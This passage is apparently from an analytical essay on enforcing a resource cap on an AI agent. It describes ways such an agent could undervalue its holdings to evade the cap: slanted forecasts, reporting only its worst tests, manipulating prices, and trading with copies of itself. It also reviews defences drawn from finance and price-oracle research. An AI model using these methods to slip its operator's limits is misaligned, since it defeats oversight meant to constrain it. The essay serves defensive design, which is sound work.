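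Another contract counted only days when an index was above 3,849.97. The index was at 3,774.88, so Velissaris had the code subtract 200 from that bound. The fund listed the contract at about $274,000 and later at $342,000. The index never reached the real bound, and the contract expired worthless. In other models he changed the number of trading days in a year, normally about 252, to as many as 430.

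The SEC says the funds were overvalued by more than $1 billion by September 2020. The funds claimed about $3 billion of assets as of 2021, according to *Founder and Former Chief Investment Officer of Infinity Q Pleads Guilty*, InsuranceNewsNet's reprint of the prosecutors' announcement that Velissaris had admitted securities fraud. An error of a third is far larger than the London traders could have produced while staying within dealers' quotes.

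An agent seeking a low value could make the opposite edits, such as raising the lower bound until no day counted. It would not need access to the code if it could supply the terms of the contract. A model has the same weakness if an agent helped write it or maintains files that it reads.

### Banks that need low numbers

Bank capital rules give a closer parallel to a cap, because a bank gains from reporting *less* risk. Regulators let large banks use their own models to estimate how much their trading positions could lose, and a lower estimate means a bank needs less capital. Outsiders can check the estimates afterwards. If a bank reports the loss it expects to exceed on one trading day in a hundred, its losses should exceed that figure two or three times a year. If they exceed it much more often, the bank has probably reported too little risk.

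Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, used these violations to look for slanting. When a bank's equity capital fell, its losses exceeded its self-reported risk levels substantially more often in the following quarter. The effect was especially common at banks with large trading operations and when the whole financial system was under stress. Bad luck or an outdated model might explain part of this pattern, since a bank may lose capital in the same turmoil that makes its model fail. To separate these causes from deliberate under-reporting, Begley and colleagues used a threshold in the international rules at which the benefit of under-reporting changes abruptly, and found further evidence that banks were trying to save capital.

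Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, ruled out another possible explanation by comparing banks that had lent to the same borrower through a syndicate, a group of banks that share a loan. Banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loan. The difference was larger when the loan was large, risky or hard for outsiders to assess. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained loan interest rates less well, which suggests that they contained less real information.

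If agents respond to incentives in the same way, their valuations will be least reliable when they are close to their cap and for the assets that are hardest to judge. An average error measured when an agent was well below its cap would then be a poor guide to its behaviour at the cap.

### What an agent knows about its own work

An agent that writes a program knows how the program performs, which customers have asked for it, and what improving it would take. The overseer may know only what the agent has put in its report. Suppose the program would earn $100 a year indefinitely and is worth $1,000. The agent forecasts $90 a year, predicts that a competitor will make the program obsolete in ten years, and suggests a 12.5 percent discount rate because software is risky. An auditor might find each of these assumptions reasonable, but together they reduce the calculated value to $498, which gives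 the agent $502 of headroom.

The agent could also select the evidence. If it ran twenty tests and submitted the five worst results, each result would be genuine. It could leave the program's documentation unfinished, which lowers what a buyer would pay but doesn't hinder the agent as long as it remembers how the program works. Or it could delay selling to customers until after the valuation, so that the program has no record of income.

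An undervalued program has no counterparty to object to its value, and its owner is content to keep it. By contrast, the banks on the other side of JPMorgan's trades noticed that its traders' values differed from their own, and disputes over how much collateral to post reached $690 million. Infinity Q's counterparties also valued its contracts at very different amounts, and investors who want their money back eventually test whether an overvalued fund can pay.

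The operator can compare forecasts with results, as bank supervisors do. If the program earns $100 in a year instead of the predicted $90, the forecast was too low. But by then the agent has had a year to use the extra room under the cap, and the claim that the program will be obsolete in ten years takes ten years to disprove. Results are also weak evidence if the agent controls them, because an agent that has forecast $90 can stop looking for customers when it reaches $90.

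An asset's later results, even when honestly reported, may not show what it was worth earlier. In February 2026 the SEC settled a case against Madison Capital, which had sold loans to funds it advised. BDO's *SEC Enforcement* explains that the firm kept using its pre-pandemic pricing method after buyers had begun to demand discounts. Paul, Weiss' *SEC Charges Adviser Over Principal Trade Practices in Season and Sell Program* notes that all but one of the 143 loans had been repaid or were still performing. The firm still reimbursed the funds about $5 million and paid a $900,000 penalty, because the loans' good performance afterwards did not show that the original price was fair.

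### An independent valuer or a second AI

Instead of letting the agent value its own assets, the operator could hire a valuation firm or give the job to another AI system.

This would prevent the simplest abuses. In May 2012 JPMorgan required its traders to use midpoints from an independent pricing service. The collateral disputes fell from $520 million on April 20 to $66 million by May 10 and $25 million by May 25. The remedy worked because outside dealers were quoting prices for the same contracts, so the bank could replace the traders' judgement with a rule based on data the traders did not supply.

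Infinity Q also had a nominally independent valuer. In 2018, the company that administered its mutual fund warned the firm that a value still counted as the adviser's own if the adviser could change the inputs, even when it came from the outside service's model. The SEC alleges that when an auditor later sent a contract to an outside expert for revaluation, Velissaris supplied a forged copy of the terms, so even a correct calculation would have given the wrong value. Madison Capital's pricing had also required approval from an independent review agent, but the firm still used an outdated method.

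Valuers may lack information even when nobody deceives them. A co-head of Houlihan Lokey's private credit valuation practice told Financial Advisor's *Flawed Valuations Threaten $1.7 Trillion Private Credit Boom* that "We don't always get unfettered access to credits". The funds also pay for these valuations, so a valuer who is too strict may lose a client. An operator can avoid this conflict by paying the valuer itself, unless the operator also wants a low figure.

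A second AI system would be cheaper and could value everything daily instead of quarterly. It could also read an entire program or run its own tests, which would make it much harder for the agent to report only favorable results. But it would need to get the original files and logs from a system the agent cannot edit, because if it relied on the agent's summary, it would repeat the agent's errors. An agent that submits hundreds of items could also learn which descriptions bring low values, much as the trading programs learned which orders brought profits. Two copies of the same model might miss the same errors, and if both worked under the same kind of cap, both would gain from a lenient standard.

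Using several valuers helps with some of this. Suppose three of them value a program at $500, $720 and $1,000. If the operator takes the middle figure, corrupting the lowest valuer to report even less changes nothing. But the method protects only against errors that the valuers make separately. If all three use the agent's forecast of $90 a year instead of the true $100, all three values, including the middle one, are 10 percent too low.

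According to WilmerHale, SEC staff guidance emphasizes timely information about borrowers and regular comparisons of a model's results with evidence such as similar transactions. Recent enforcement cases have also examined whether firms followed their stated methods and kept records of their decisions. Checking methods and records is useful for a cap because an operator can often show that someone changed a discount rate without explanation, even when it cannot show what the right rate was.

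The error that would remain depends on the asset. For contracts with dealer quotes, a rule requiring the midpoint would have removed the whole $512 million difference at JPMorgan. Many funds already submit private loans to outside valuers, so the typical gap of about five points is a rough guide to the error that would remain for those loans, though the gap is 14 to 36 points for some troubled borrowers. No comparable figures exist for programs and datasets that agents have made. An operator who wants to be safe could count each asset at the highest value that any competent valuer would defend. The loan to Magenta Buyer would then count at 79 cents on the dollar instead of 46. If it was really worth 46, the agent holding it would lose 33 cents of headroom for every dollar lent.

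## Price measures that are harder to manipulate

When a resource trades on a market, the operator can still use market prices without relying on the latest one. Index providers and lending platforms already do this because people can profit from manipulating the prices that these providers and platforms publish or use. Their methods make the measured price more expensive to manipulate, but often slower to reflect real changes.

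### Averages over time

In the 1,000-unit example, a $100 round trip lowered the price from $10 to $9 at the moment of the reading and took $900 off the measured value of the units the agent kept. If the operator instead averaged the prices at the end of each of the last ten hours, a single $9 price would lower the average by only 10 cents. To lower the average by a dollar, the agent could push the price down by a dollar at the end of every hour. If the price recovered each time before the agent bought back, this would cost $1,000, more than the $900 of headroom gained. Pushing harder in fewer hours would cost even more, because the cost of a round trip rises with the square of its size.

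| Hours in the average | Cost of lowering it by $1 | Average one hour after the price doubles to $20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $20.00 |
| 10 | $1,000 | $11.00 |
| 24 | $2,400 | $10.42 |
| 100 | $10,000 | $10.10 |

The last column matters because a stale average can loosen the cap without any manipulation. Suppose the price doubles to about $20, and an hour later an agent at its cap spends its $1,000 in cash on 50 units. Under the ten-hour average, the units count as $550, so the agent gains $450 of headroom until the average catches up. *Ormer* (2024) describes a similar weakness in price feeds, where the errors of a long average give traders new opportunities for arbitrage.

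Averaging also relies on the price recovering. If the price stays at $9 after a single sale, every later reading in the window is low and the agent doesn't have to sell again. In the Manifold experiment, more than half of a bet's effect remained after 60 days, so even a month-long average would have given little protection.

### Price feeds in decentralized finance

Decentralized finance consists of lending and trading platforms that run as programs on a blockchain. Many of them use a *time-weighted average price*. The program keeps a running total C, which grows by the current price multiplied by the time that price lasts. The average between times t₀ and t₁ is

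(C₁ − C₀) / (t₁ − t₀)

*ACon²* (2022) attributes a price manipulation at the lending platform Inverse Finance mainly to too short a window. The manipulated coin was a minor one, and the price-feed network Chainlink offered no alternative feed for it. An operator might likewise find that good price feeds exist mainly for resources whose prices were already hard to manipulate.

In *Uniswap v3 TWAP Oracles in Proof of Stake*, Adams, Wan and Zinsmeister (2022) estimated what an attack on a longer window would require. They work for Uniswap Labs, which develops the exchange they studied. The exchange runs on Ethereum, a blockchain that adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds, so a 30-minute window covers 150 blocks. It uses a geometric average, which multiplies the 150 prices together and takes the 150th root. To raise this average by 20 percent with one false price, an attacker would have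 to multiply that price by 1.2¹⁵⁰, or more than 700 billion. In one large market for ether, Ethereum's currency, this would have taken about $710 billion in September 2022. Keeping the false price in place for a second block would have reduced the amount to $978 million.

These figures are the capital an attacker needs, which can be far more than the attacker loses. An attacker who can reverse the trade before anyone else responds loses only the fees. At this market's rate of 0.05 percent each way, the fees on $978 million come to about $1 million.

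Normally other traders would profit from the false price and leave the attacker with a large loss. But *validators*, who assemble the blocks, can keep other people's trades out of their blocks, and they know a few minutes ahead which blocks they will assemble. Adams and colleagues estimate that a validator with 1 percent of the network gets three blocks in a row about once every five months, while one with 10 percent gets them 181 times a month. Mackinga, Nadahalli and Wattenhofer (2022), in *TWAP Oracle Attacks*, found that colluding with whoever assembles two consecutive blocks makes manipulation orders of magnitude cheaper. They also describe a cheaper attack that needs only one block, and question whether the cost rises in proportion to the window, as it does in the table above.

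One remedy is to limit how far a single update can move the average. Adams and colleagues calculate that if the average counted at most a 2.5-fold price change per block, an attacker would have to control about 30 blocks to move it by 20 percent. However, *Exploring Vulnerabilities and Concerns in Solana Smart Contracts* (2025) points out that a limit on price changes can also exclude a real jump in price.

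### Averages and medians across markets

An operator can also combine prices from several markets. Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi (2026), in *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles*, calculated what this adds when every market follows the constant-product rule, the formula behind the earlier prediction-market example. If a market's reserve contains y dollars, moving its price up or down by a factor r costs

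y(√r + 1/√r − 2)

With $10,000 in the reserve, an attacker loses about $23 by lowering a price from $10 to $9.09 and about $1,213 by halving it, if the goods traded are valued at the original price. An agent that keeps 1,000 units would gain $909 of headroom from the $23 attack.

Suppose the operator uses ten such markets with equal reserves. The cheapest way to lower the mean price to $9.09 is to lower all ten prices equally, which costs about $227. The agent can lower the median (the middle price) by moving only half of them, which costs about $114. Müller and colleagues find that for small changes the mean is generally more expensive to move than the median, provided each market's weight is proportional to its reserve.

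They warn that the mean can become vulnerable to manipulation when someone wants a very large change. After an attacker has tripled the price in one market, each further increase there costs less than the one before, so concentrating on a single market can be cheaper. This is less of a problem for a cap, because the agent wants a low price and no price can fall below zero, so a market with a tenth of the weight can lower the mean by at most a tenth.

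The median does better when manipulators pay mainly to gain influence over a price and little to move it further. *Optimal Benchmark Design under Costly Manipulation* (Hernando-Veciana, 2025) compares benchmarks by the minimum cost of moving them a given distance. The mean is best if there is no fixed cost per price and each further dollar of movement costs more than the last. The median is best if there is only a fixed cost. When both kinds of cost matter, the best choice can be a *trimmed mean*, which leaves out the highest and lowest prices before averaging. For example, suppose all prices start out equal and moving any one of them by q dollars costs q² dollars plus a fixed $12. To make a $1 shift in the benchmark as expensive as possible, the operator should discard the top and bottom quarter of the prices.

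Advertised rates for processor time probably resemble the fixed-cost case, because setting up as a provider is expensive but changing an advertised rate costs almost nothing until a customer accepts it. In the H100 example, one provider with 25 percent of the weight lowered the weighted average from $2 to about $1.75. The median of the 15 providers' rates would have stayed at $2.

Neither method helps much if the markets aren't independent. One company could list the same processors under several names and be counted several times in the median. Arbitrage, by contrast, can help the operator. Müller and colleagues show that if traders immediately remove every price difference between markets, an attacker has to move the price in all of them, and the mean and the median then cost the same to manipulate.

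### Weighting trades by size

Within one market, the operator has to decide how much each trade should count. Suppose nine trades of 100 units take place at $10, and the agent then sells one unit for $5. If all ten trades count equally, the average price is $9.50, and an agent with 1,000 other units gains $500 of headroom for a $5 loss on the sale. The *volume-weighted average price* counts each trade in proportion to its size. By that measure the average is $9.99, and the agent gains only about $6 of headroom.

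*Robust benchmark design* (Duffie and Dworczak, 2021) treats the choice of how to weight trades in a price benchmark as a statistical problem. In its model, each trade's price is a noisy estimate of the true value. Some traders profit if the benchmark is wrong, but they have to trade at a loss to distort a price. The benchmark's administrator cannot see who these traders are or how much they would gain. The administrator does see the price and size of every trade, and chooses a weight for each size, knowing that the weights will affect how people trade. The best weights minimize the benchmark's average squared error.

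The World Economic Forum's *How to make financial benchmarks more robust* (2014), an article by Duffie and Dworczak, explains the result from an early version of the model. Small trades should have almost no weight because they are cheap to distort. The article cites oil traders who reportedly sold a little oil at a loss to lower a published price, then bought shiploads at that price. Weight should rise with trade size but level off for large trades, since the traders with the most to gain may be willing to make very large ones.

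If all trades of 100 units or more have the same weight, a manipulator can split a 1,000-unit trade into ten 100-unit trades and get ten times the influence. If weights are proportional to size, splitting a trade does not change its total weight. Duffie and Dworczak prove that the volume-weighted average is the best unbiased benchmark of this kind when the administrator cannot detect or deter splitting.

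The best benchmark still allows some manipulation. Eliminating it is usually impossible, and even where it is possible, it requires using honest trades so inefficiently that the benchmark becomes less accurate. An operator might still accept lower accuracy to eliminate manipulation, because the model treats errors in both directions as equally bad, while a cap fails mainly when the reading is too low.

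In a different model with one large trader, Jarrow and Li (2022) find that volume weighting encourages manipulation and equal weighting discourages it, partly because the large trader's own volume gives that trader more influence over the weighted price. An agent could exploit this by selling large quantities to a copy of itself at a low price. The operator therefore needs to exclude trades between related agents before calculating any weights.

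The weighting method may also matter less than the length of the window. The Full FX's *FX Fixes* describes a study of currency benchmarks that compared windows of one, five and 20 minutes and found that the weighting method was of secondary importance.

### Weighting markets by liquidity and competition

A large volume of trade does not guarantee that a market is hard to manipulate, because one trader may dominate it. In the 2018 working paper that introduced the capacity share, Zhang also asks how a benchmark should combine prices from several markets when the same manipulator can trade in all of them. If manipulation is the only source of error, the best weight for each market is proportional to

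liquidity × (liquidity / manipulator's part of it)

Liquidity here is the number of extra units that all traders together would buy if the price fell by a dollar. Suppose two markets for processor time each have a liquidity of 100 units per dollar, and the agent accounts for 10 of those units in the first market and 50 in the second. The second factor, which measures competition, is then 10 in the first market and 2 in the second. The weights are proportional to 100 × 10 and 100 × 2, so the first market should count five times as much, even if both have the same volume.

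Zhang applied this idea to the VIX, the volatility index that looked very easy to manipulate in the same model. The official formula weights each option according to its *strike price* (the level of the S&P 500 stock index at which its owner may buy or sell) and the distance to the neighbouring strike prices. As a result, it often gives a lot of weight to rarely traded options with strike prices far from the current level of the S&P 500.

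Zhang's alternative uses the tendency of options with similar strike prices to move together. Zhang used prices from 92 dates between 2010 and 2017 to estimate how closely they move and how informative each one is about volatility. The new formula gives less weight to options that are easy to manipulate and relies instead on options with nearby strike prices. Because a manipulator would respond to the new weights, Zhang searched for weights that would still be the best choice after that response.

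Zhang used a model to predict that the redesigned index would cut the variance caused by manipulation by a factor of 140 and keep 68.8 percent of the VIX's sensitivity to real changes in volatility. Because variance is measured in squared units, the typical distortion would be about 12 times smaller. Zhang had no data on the number of traders in each option, so he assumed ten equal ones, and he also had to assume the size of the manipulator's position.

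An operator could borrow the method for similar resources, for instance by valuing a rare type of processor mostly from the prices of common ones. It would not work for a unique dataset, because there is nothing similar to price it from. Zhang's index also loses sensitivity by leaning toward its historical average, so a similar measure for processor time would understate a real price increase and let the agent buy more than it should.

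### The highest recent price

A lender loses money if it overvalues collateral, as Adams and colleagues explain, so a cautious lender uses the low end of the plausible price range. An operator who wants to be sure an agent stays within its cap needs to guard against undervaluation instead, and should use the high end.

If the operator counts every unit at the highest daily price of the past 30 days, pushing today's price from $10 to $9 achieves nothing by itself. The agent would have to keep the price down for 30 consecutive days, which would cost about $3,000 if the price recovered each day, and a single day at $10 would restart the 30 days. A real price increase counts immediately. This avoids the main weakness of a long average, which lets the agent buy at the new price while its units still count at the old one.

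The drawback appears when prices fall. If new data centres open and the price of processor time drops from $10 to $5 an hour, an agent's hours still count at $10 each for a month. With a $10,000 cap, the agent can hold only 1,000 hours, even though 2,000 hours are now worth $10,000.

Rivals can also exploit the rule. Suppose an agent holds 1,000 units under a $10,000 cap, and a competitor buys one unit in a thin market for $15, overpaying by only $5. The agent's holding then counts as $15,000 for the next 30 days. If the rules force the agent to sell, the competitor can buy its units cheaply. Hernando-Veciana notes a similar danger in decentralized lending, where pushing down the price of a borrower's collateral to trigger an automatic sale may be profitable.

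The operator can reduce this danger by ignoring small or isolated trades, but it may then miss a real price increase in a market with few trades. It can also let an agent over its cap keep what it has but take in nothing new. A competitor could still stop the agent from growing for a month, but could not force a sale.

### Self-declared values

All these methods need other people's trades, but one that the economist Arnold Harberger proposed in 1962 needs only the possibility of a trade. Tax authorities in Latin America were struggling with undervalued property, and he suggested letting owners declare the value themselves and pay tax on it. Anyone could then buy the property at the declared value, so an owner who declared too little would save tax but risk losing the property.

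Eric Posner and Glen Weyl developed the idea in their 2018 book *Radical Markets*. They proposed a public register of self-declared values for most private property, with a yearly tax of roughly 7 percent. Their main aim was to move property to people who would make better use of it. They also showed that owners would declare more than their property is worth to them if there were no tax, in the hope of a profitable sale, and less if the tax were too high.

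A cap could use the same principle without a tax, because every declared dollar uses up headroom. Suppose a dataset is worth $1,000 to an agent, and the most that anyone else would pay is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $2,000. If the agent values a dollar of headroom at m dollars, its best declaration is

1,500 − 1,000m

The agent declares the true value of $1,000 when m = 0.5, $1,300 when m = 0.2, and $700 when m = 0.8. Overstating the value at 0.2 only makes the cap stricter. In this example, the agent does best by declaring the true value when m equals the chance that someone would buy the dataset at that value, which is one half.

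The chance that a buyer turns up is small for most resources that lack a market price. If it is only one in a hundred, an agent with an m of 0.1 does best to declare a value of zero. The threat of a purchase also does not deter an agent if the buyer is a copy of it that will lend the dataset back. And a competitor might buy one essential file in the middle of a job, even at an honest price, just to disrupt the job.

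The scheme fails for skill and trust. No buyer can take away an agent's ability to write good software or its customers' confidence in it, so the agent could declare each to be worth a dollar without risking its loss. Account access usually cannot be transferred either. Data and software can be, but the seller may keep a copy. The agent would lose them only if the operator could make sure the agent deleted every copy, including anything it had learned from the data and stored elsewhere.

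Classical Athens had a procedure, called *antidosis*, that compared whole fortunes. The city required its richest citizens to pay for public services such as a warship or a festival chorus. A man assigned one of these duties could name someone he considered richer and challenge him to either take over the duty or exchange estates. If the other man refused both, a court decided which of them had to pay.

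Exchanging all holdings includes the extra value of things that are more useful together, which buying single items does not. If an agent declared a total of $9,000, another agent could challenge it to swap all their holdings. But each agent would keep its own skills and reputation. Athenian law also left out some wealth by exempting property in the silver mines from the inventories.

### The cost of moving a reading

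The test for any of these defenses is whether moving the reading costs the agent more than the resulting headroom is worth to it:

cost of moving the reading > m × headroom gained

Designers of price feeds also compare the cost of manipulation with the possible gain. According to *Vault as a credit instrument* (2026), Angeris and Chitra established formal conditions in 2020 under which manipulating a price feed is unprofitable. Müller and colleagues recommend that creating and maintaining a false price should cost far more than anyone could gain from it.

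For a cap, the inequality is hard to satisfy for very small changes. Consider again an agent with Q units in a market where each unit sold lowers the price by λ. The operator averages T hourly prices, and the price recovers after every sale. If the agent sells s units each hour and later buys them back, it spends Tλs² to lower the average by λs. Counting only the units it keeps, it gains λs(Q − s) of headroom. The manipulation pays as long as the average falls by less than

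λmQ / (T + m)

This limit is always above zero if the agent has any use for headroom. Averaging therefore shrinks the profitable distortions but doesn't remove them, although trading fees would eliminate the smallest ones. The table gives the limit for the agent with 1,000 units at $10 each.

| Value of a dollar of headroom | 1 hour | 10 hours | 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | $1.67 | $0.20 | $0.02 |
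| $1 | $5.00 | $0.91 | $0.10 |
| $5 | $8.33 | $3.33 | $0.48 |

An operator who can tolerate a 2 percent error could use a ten-hour average for the agent in the first row. For the agent in the last row, the same tolerance would require an average over about 250 hours, which would take more than ten days to catch up with a real change in price. The operator has to choose the window before knowing how much the agent will value headroom.

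## Prices set independently of the agent

Averages, medians and volume weights make a price more expensive to manipulate, but an agent that badly needs headroom may still pay to do it. An operator who does not want to guess how badly the agent needs headroom could look for a price list that the agent cannot influence.

### What independence requires

Let e stand for everything the agent does not cause, such as the weather, the state of technology and what other people wanted before the agent did anything. Let a stand for the agent's whole course of action, and p(a, e) for the price list that results. The list is *independent* of the agent if

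p(a, e) = p(a′, e)

for every e and every two courses of action a and a′. An independent list may still change every day, as long as it would have changed in the same way whatever the agent did.

The definition covers every way the agent could influence the prices, including trading, publishing a discouraging report, and persuading the operator to revise a price. It should also cover influence by the agent's copies, because otherwise one copy could move the prices for another. The agent may still predict the list and choose its holdings accordingly.

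Setting prices independently of the agent stops it from gaining extra headroom by selling just before a reading. In the 1,000-unit example, the agent sells 100 units for $950 and pushes the market price down to $9. If the list price stays at $10, the remaining 900 units count as $9,000 and the total, including the $950, is $9,950. The agent gains $50 of headroom, the same amount it lost on the sale.

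### A fixed price list

The simplest independent price list is one that the operator writes before the agent starts and never changes. The agent cannot change this list by trading, but it must also be unable to edit the file. The list can include resources that have no market, since the operator can choose any weight. If the weights come from market prices, those prices should also predate the agent's copies and earlier versions, or the list will reflect their trades.

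With a fixed list, the cap becomes a limit on weighted quantities, and the market value of what it allows can drift far from B. To see how far, let ℓᵢ be the list price of resource i, pᵢ its current market price, and R the largest of the ratios pᵢ/ℓᵢ. Then

p₁q₁ + … + pₙqₙ = (p₁/ℓ₁)ℓ₁q₁ + … + (pₙ/ℓₙ)ℓₙqₙ ≤ R(ℓ₁q₁ + … + ℓₙqₙ) ≤ RB

The agent reaches this maximum by holding only the resource with the largest ratio. Suppose B is $100 and two resources each have a list price of $1, but one of them now trades at $3. The agent can hold 100 units of that one, worth $300. It still has to pay for them, so if it starts with $100 in cash, it must earn another $200 to fill the cap this way. If it then sold all 100 units at once, it would have $300 in cash and be $200 over the cap, so it has a reason to keep its wealth in the resource that the list underprices.

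If the agent drives the price from $3 to $4, its holding is worth more, but it still cannot hold more than 100 units. An hour of processor time does the same work at either price, so a fixed price list may be enough for an operator who mainly wants to limit how much computing an agent can do. Market value matters more if the agent could exchange those hours for something else.

A longer list makes the worst ratio larger, because the agent can choose whichever price is most out of date. The table shows the typical value of R if prices move independently of each other, are as likely to rise as to fall, and have an annual volatility of 50 percent.

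| Age of the list | One resource | 10 resources | 100 resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Three months | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| One year | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.4 |

Inflation creates a similar gap between cash and everything else. If the prices of goods rise by 3 percent a year for ten years, R reaches about 1.34 even if no good becomes more expensive relative to the others. The agent can hold the same quantity of goods as before, but the $100 of cash it may hold buys only what $74 used to. The operator can correct this by raising B and the list prices of goods in line with a national price index, which no ordinary agent could move. This adjustment does not correct the gap for a resource whose price has tripled while the others stayed the same.

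### Trading against outdated prices

Mutual funds provide evidence that people exploit gaps like these. Investors can usually buy and sell shares in an American mutual fund once a day, at a price based on the last trade in each asset the fund owns. For Japanese shares, those trades took place many hours before the fund set its price.

Suppose good news has raised the value of a fund's 100 shares to $10.20 each, but the fund still sells new shares for $10. A newcomer buys ten. The fund now has $1,120 for 110 shares, or about $10.18 a share. The newcomer has gained about $1.80 at the expense of the other investors, a loss called *dilution*.

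Zitzewitz (2003), in *Who Cares About Shareholders?*, calculated that investors could earn 35 to 70 percent a year by trading on outdated prices in international funds, and 10 to 25 percent in funds that held small-company shares, high-yield bonds or convertible bonds. Dilution in international funds rose from 0.56 percent of assets a year in 1998–99 to 1.14 percent in 2001, so investors were evidently making these trades.

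The traders only had to notice which prices were out of date and in which direction, without manipulating anything. Making a price list independent therefore does not protect it from this kind of trading. A capped agent could sell whatever the list overvalues and buy whatever the list undervalues. Suppose it holds 100 units that the list counts at $2 each but that sell for $1 each. Selling them lowers its measured total from $200 to $100, and it can then spend the $100 on something that counts for less than it costs.

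The funds could have updated their prices using later information from other markets. Zitzewitz found that the vast majority did not, despite the losses and pressure from the regulator. Funds with higher fees and more insiders on their boards did less to protect investors or acted more slowly. An operator that profits from its agent's work might also be slow to correct a list that lets the agent hold too much.

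The problem persists in bond funds, because many bonds go days or weeks without a trade. The UCLA Anderson Review describes research by Kuong, O'Donovan and Zhang on nearly 3,200 corporate bond funds between 2009 and 2023. The funds' reported values did not change on 31 percent of days. *Sitting bucks* (Choi, Kronlund and Oh, 2022) finds that fund returns were predictable over several days and even weeks, especially in crises, and that opportunistic traders withdrew money from overvalued funds. Choi puts the resulting dilution at about $1.2 billion a year.

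### Updating the list

Updating a price more often keeps it closer to prices elsewhere. *Measuring Arbitrage Losses and Profitability of AMM Liquidity* (2024) examined this for automated market makers, whose prices stay fixed between blocks of transactions while prices elsewhere keep moving. It used six months of prices from the exchange Binance to simulate a constant-product market that updated at intervals from 0.1 to 15 seconds. Shorter intervals led to smaller price differences and therefore smaller losses to traders who exploited them.

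Resources with the most volatile prices need the most frequent price updates. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) cites a result by Milionis and colleagues that a market maker's losses from outdated prices grow with the square of volatility. For a price list, the typical gap between the listed price and the market price grows in proportion to volatility and to the square root of the time since the last update, so a resource that is twice as volatile needs updates four times as often to keep the gap the same.

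But if the operator updates the list from market prices, the agent can influence it again. Infrequent updates give the agent fewer opportunities to do this but make each one more valuable. Suppose the operator copies market prices into the list on the first day of each month. The agent sells 100 of its 1,000 units just before the copy, which costs it at most $100 and gives it $950 of headroom for the whole month. With daily readings, keeping that headroom for 30 days would have cost up to $3,000.

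The operator could choose the day at random and keep it secret, so that the agent would have to hold the price down all month. This makes manipulation expensive again, but the listed price still depends on the agent's trades. If the agent sells 100 hours for an ordinary reason and the operator happens to pick that day, the list still records $9. A committee that sets prices by judgement has the same weakness if its members look at the market, because the agent's trades can then affect the prices they set.

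An update is fully independent only if it uses information the agent cannot affect. For example, the operator could decide in advance that the list price of processor time will fall by 2 percent a month. The list would then follow the expected trend but would not reflect unexpected changes in market prices.

### Prices from other people's trades

Perhaps the operator could use current market prices and simply leave out the agent's own trades. Auction designers do something similar. Goldberg, Hartline and colleagues, in *Competitive Auctions*, study sealed-bid auctions for an item that the seller can copy without limit, such as a film. They call an auction *bid-independent* if the price it offers each bidder depends only on the other bidders' bids. With b₋ᵢ for the list of bids without bidder i's, the price offered to i is

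tᵢ = f(b₋ᵢ)

Suppose each bidder i faces a price tᵢ that is set independently of their own bid. If their bid is high enough, they get the item and pay tᵢ. Otherwise, they get nothing and pay nothing. Goldberg and colleagues state that a deterministic auction is equivalent to one of this form if and only if it gives bidders no reason to misstate the most they would pay.

The best-known example is the second-price auction of a single item. If the bids are $10, $8 and $5, the top bidder faces a price of $8. Bidding $20 would not change that price, and bidding $7 would only lose the item.

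A price calculated without one participant can differ greatly from the price calculated with them. Suppose ten people bid $10 for a film and ninety bid $1. A seller charging everyone the same price would earn $100 at either $10 or $1. Suppose the auction instead offers each bidder whichever price would earn the most from the other 99. For someone who bid $10, the others would bring in $99 at a price of $1 and only $90 at $10, so this bidder is offered $1. For someone who bid $1, the others would bring in $100 at a price of $10 and only $99 at $1, so this bidder is offered $10 and gets nothing. The auction earns $10 in total. A cap that used this approach would need a separate price list for each agent, and two agents with identical holdings could have different measured totals.

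A more serious difficulty is that other people's bids respond to the agent in an open market, whereas in a sealed-bid auction they are fixed. When the agent sells 100 units, it sells them to the buyers who would have paid the most, and the next stranger to sell finds a buyer at only $9. Even if the operator deletes all of the agent's trades from the record, the latest remaining price is still $9. In the Manifold experiment, other people made all the trades that followed the researchers' single bets, so deleting those bets would not have removed their lasting effect on prices.

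Sealed bids for the operator's readings would help only if the agent could not trade beforehand, since the agent's earlier sales would have changed what others were willing to bid. Goldberg and colleagues also assume that bidders do not collude. An agent that persuaded a partner to bid low could affect its own price through b₋ᵢ. If the agent does most of the trading in a resource, deleting its trades may also leave almost no prices.

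### The price without the agent

The *counterfactual price* is the price that would have held if the agent had not acted, so it is independent of the agent by definition. But the operator never observes this price and has to estimate it with a model of the market.

Suppose the agent sold 100 units last month, which lowered the price by $1, and the price is now $9.50. If the effect has completely faded, the counterfactual price is also $9.50. If a third of the effect remains, it is $9.83, and if half remains, it is $10. The agent's other 900 units are therefore worth between $8,550 and $9,000. Researchers' disagreement about permanent impact leaves a $450 range in the measured total, before counting the errors that any model-based value is prone to.

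The operator also has to decide what "had not acted" means. AI safety researchers have studied this question because many proposed measures of an agent's impact compare the world with a *baseline*, a version in which the agent does nothing. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, distinguish two common baselines. In the *inaction baseline*, the agent has done nothing since the start. In the *stepwise inaction baseline*, everything happened as it actually did up to the previous moment, and the agent does nothing now.

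Only the inaction baseline is suitable for a price list. Suppose the agent sells ten units a day for ten days and the price falls from $10 to $9 without recovering. On the tenth day, the stepwise baseline gives a price of $9.10, because it includes the effects of the first nine days' sales. The inaction baseline still gives $10. *Low impact agency* (2023) discusses a third version, in which the agent does nothing from now on, but this also includes the agent's past effects.

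The longer an agent has been running, the harder it is to estimate what would have happened without it. Lindner and colleagues point out that in an environment very sensitive to small changes, the actual world soon differs fundamentally from the inaction baseline. If an agent's purchases led a supplier to open a data centre two years ago, the operator has to imagine a market without that data centre and guess whether someone else would have built one.

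Inaction can be an odd baseline. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a highway, where doing nothing would cause a crash. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) suggests a better default, such as following the road, but notes that these defaults are hard to define without reference to the task. Armstrong and Levinstein use a baseline in which the AI never switches on, but acknowledge that people would probably just try again to switch it on. Similarly, a company without its agent might have hired staff or bought another firm's agent, and either would have needed processor time. The price without the agent therefore depends on which replacement the operator assumes.

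An agent that is penalized for any departure from a baseline may undo its own work. Lindner and colleagues describe one that saves a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, collects its reward, and puts the vase back on the belt. A cap that uses a counterfactual price does not create this incentive, because it does not penalize the agent for moving the market.

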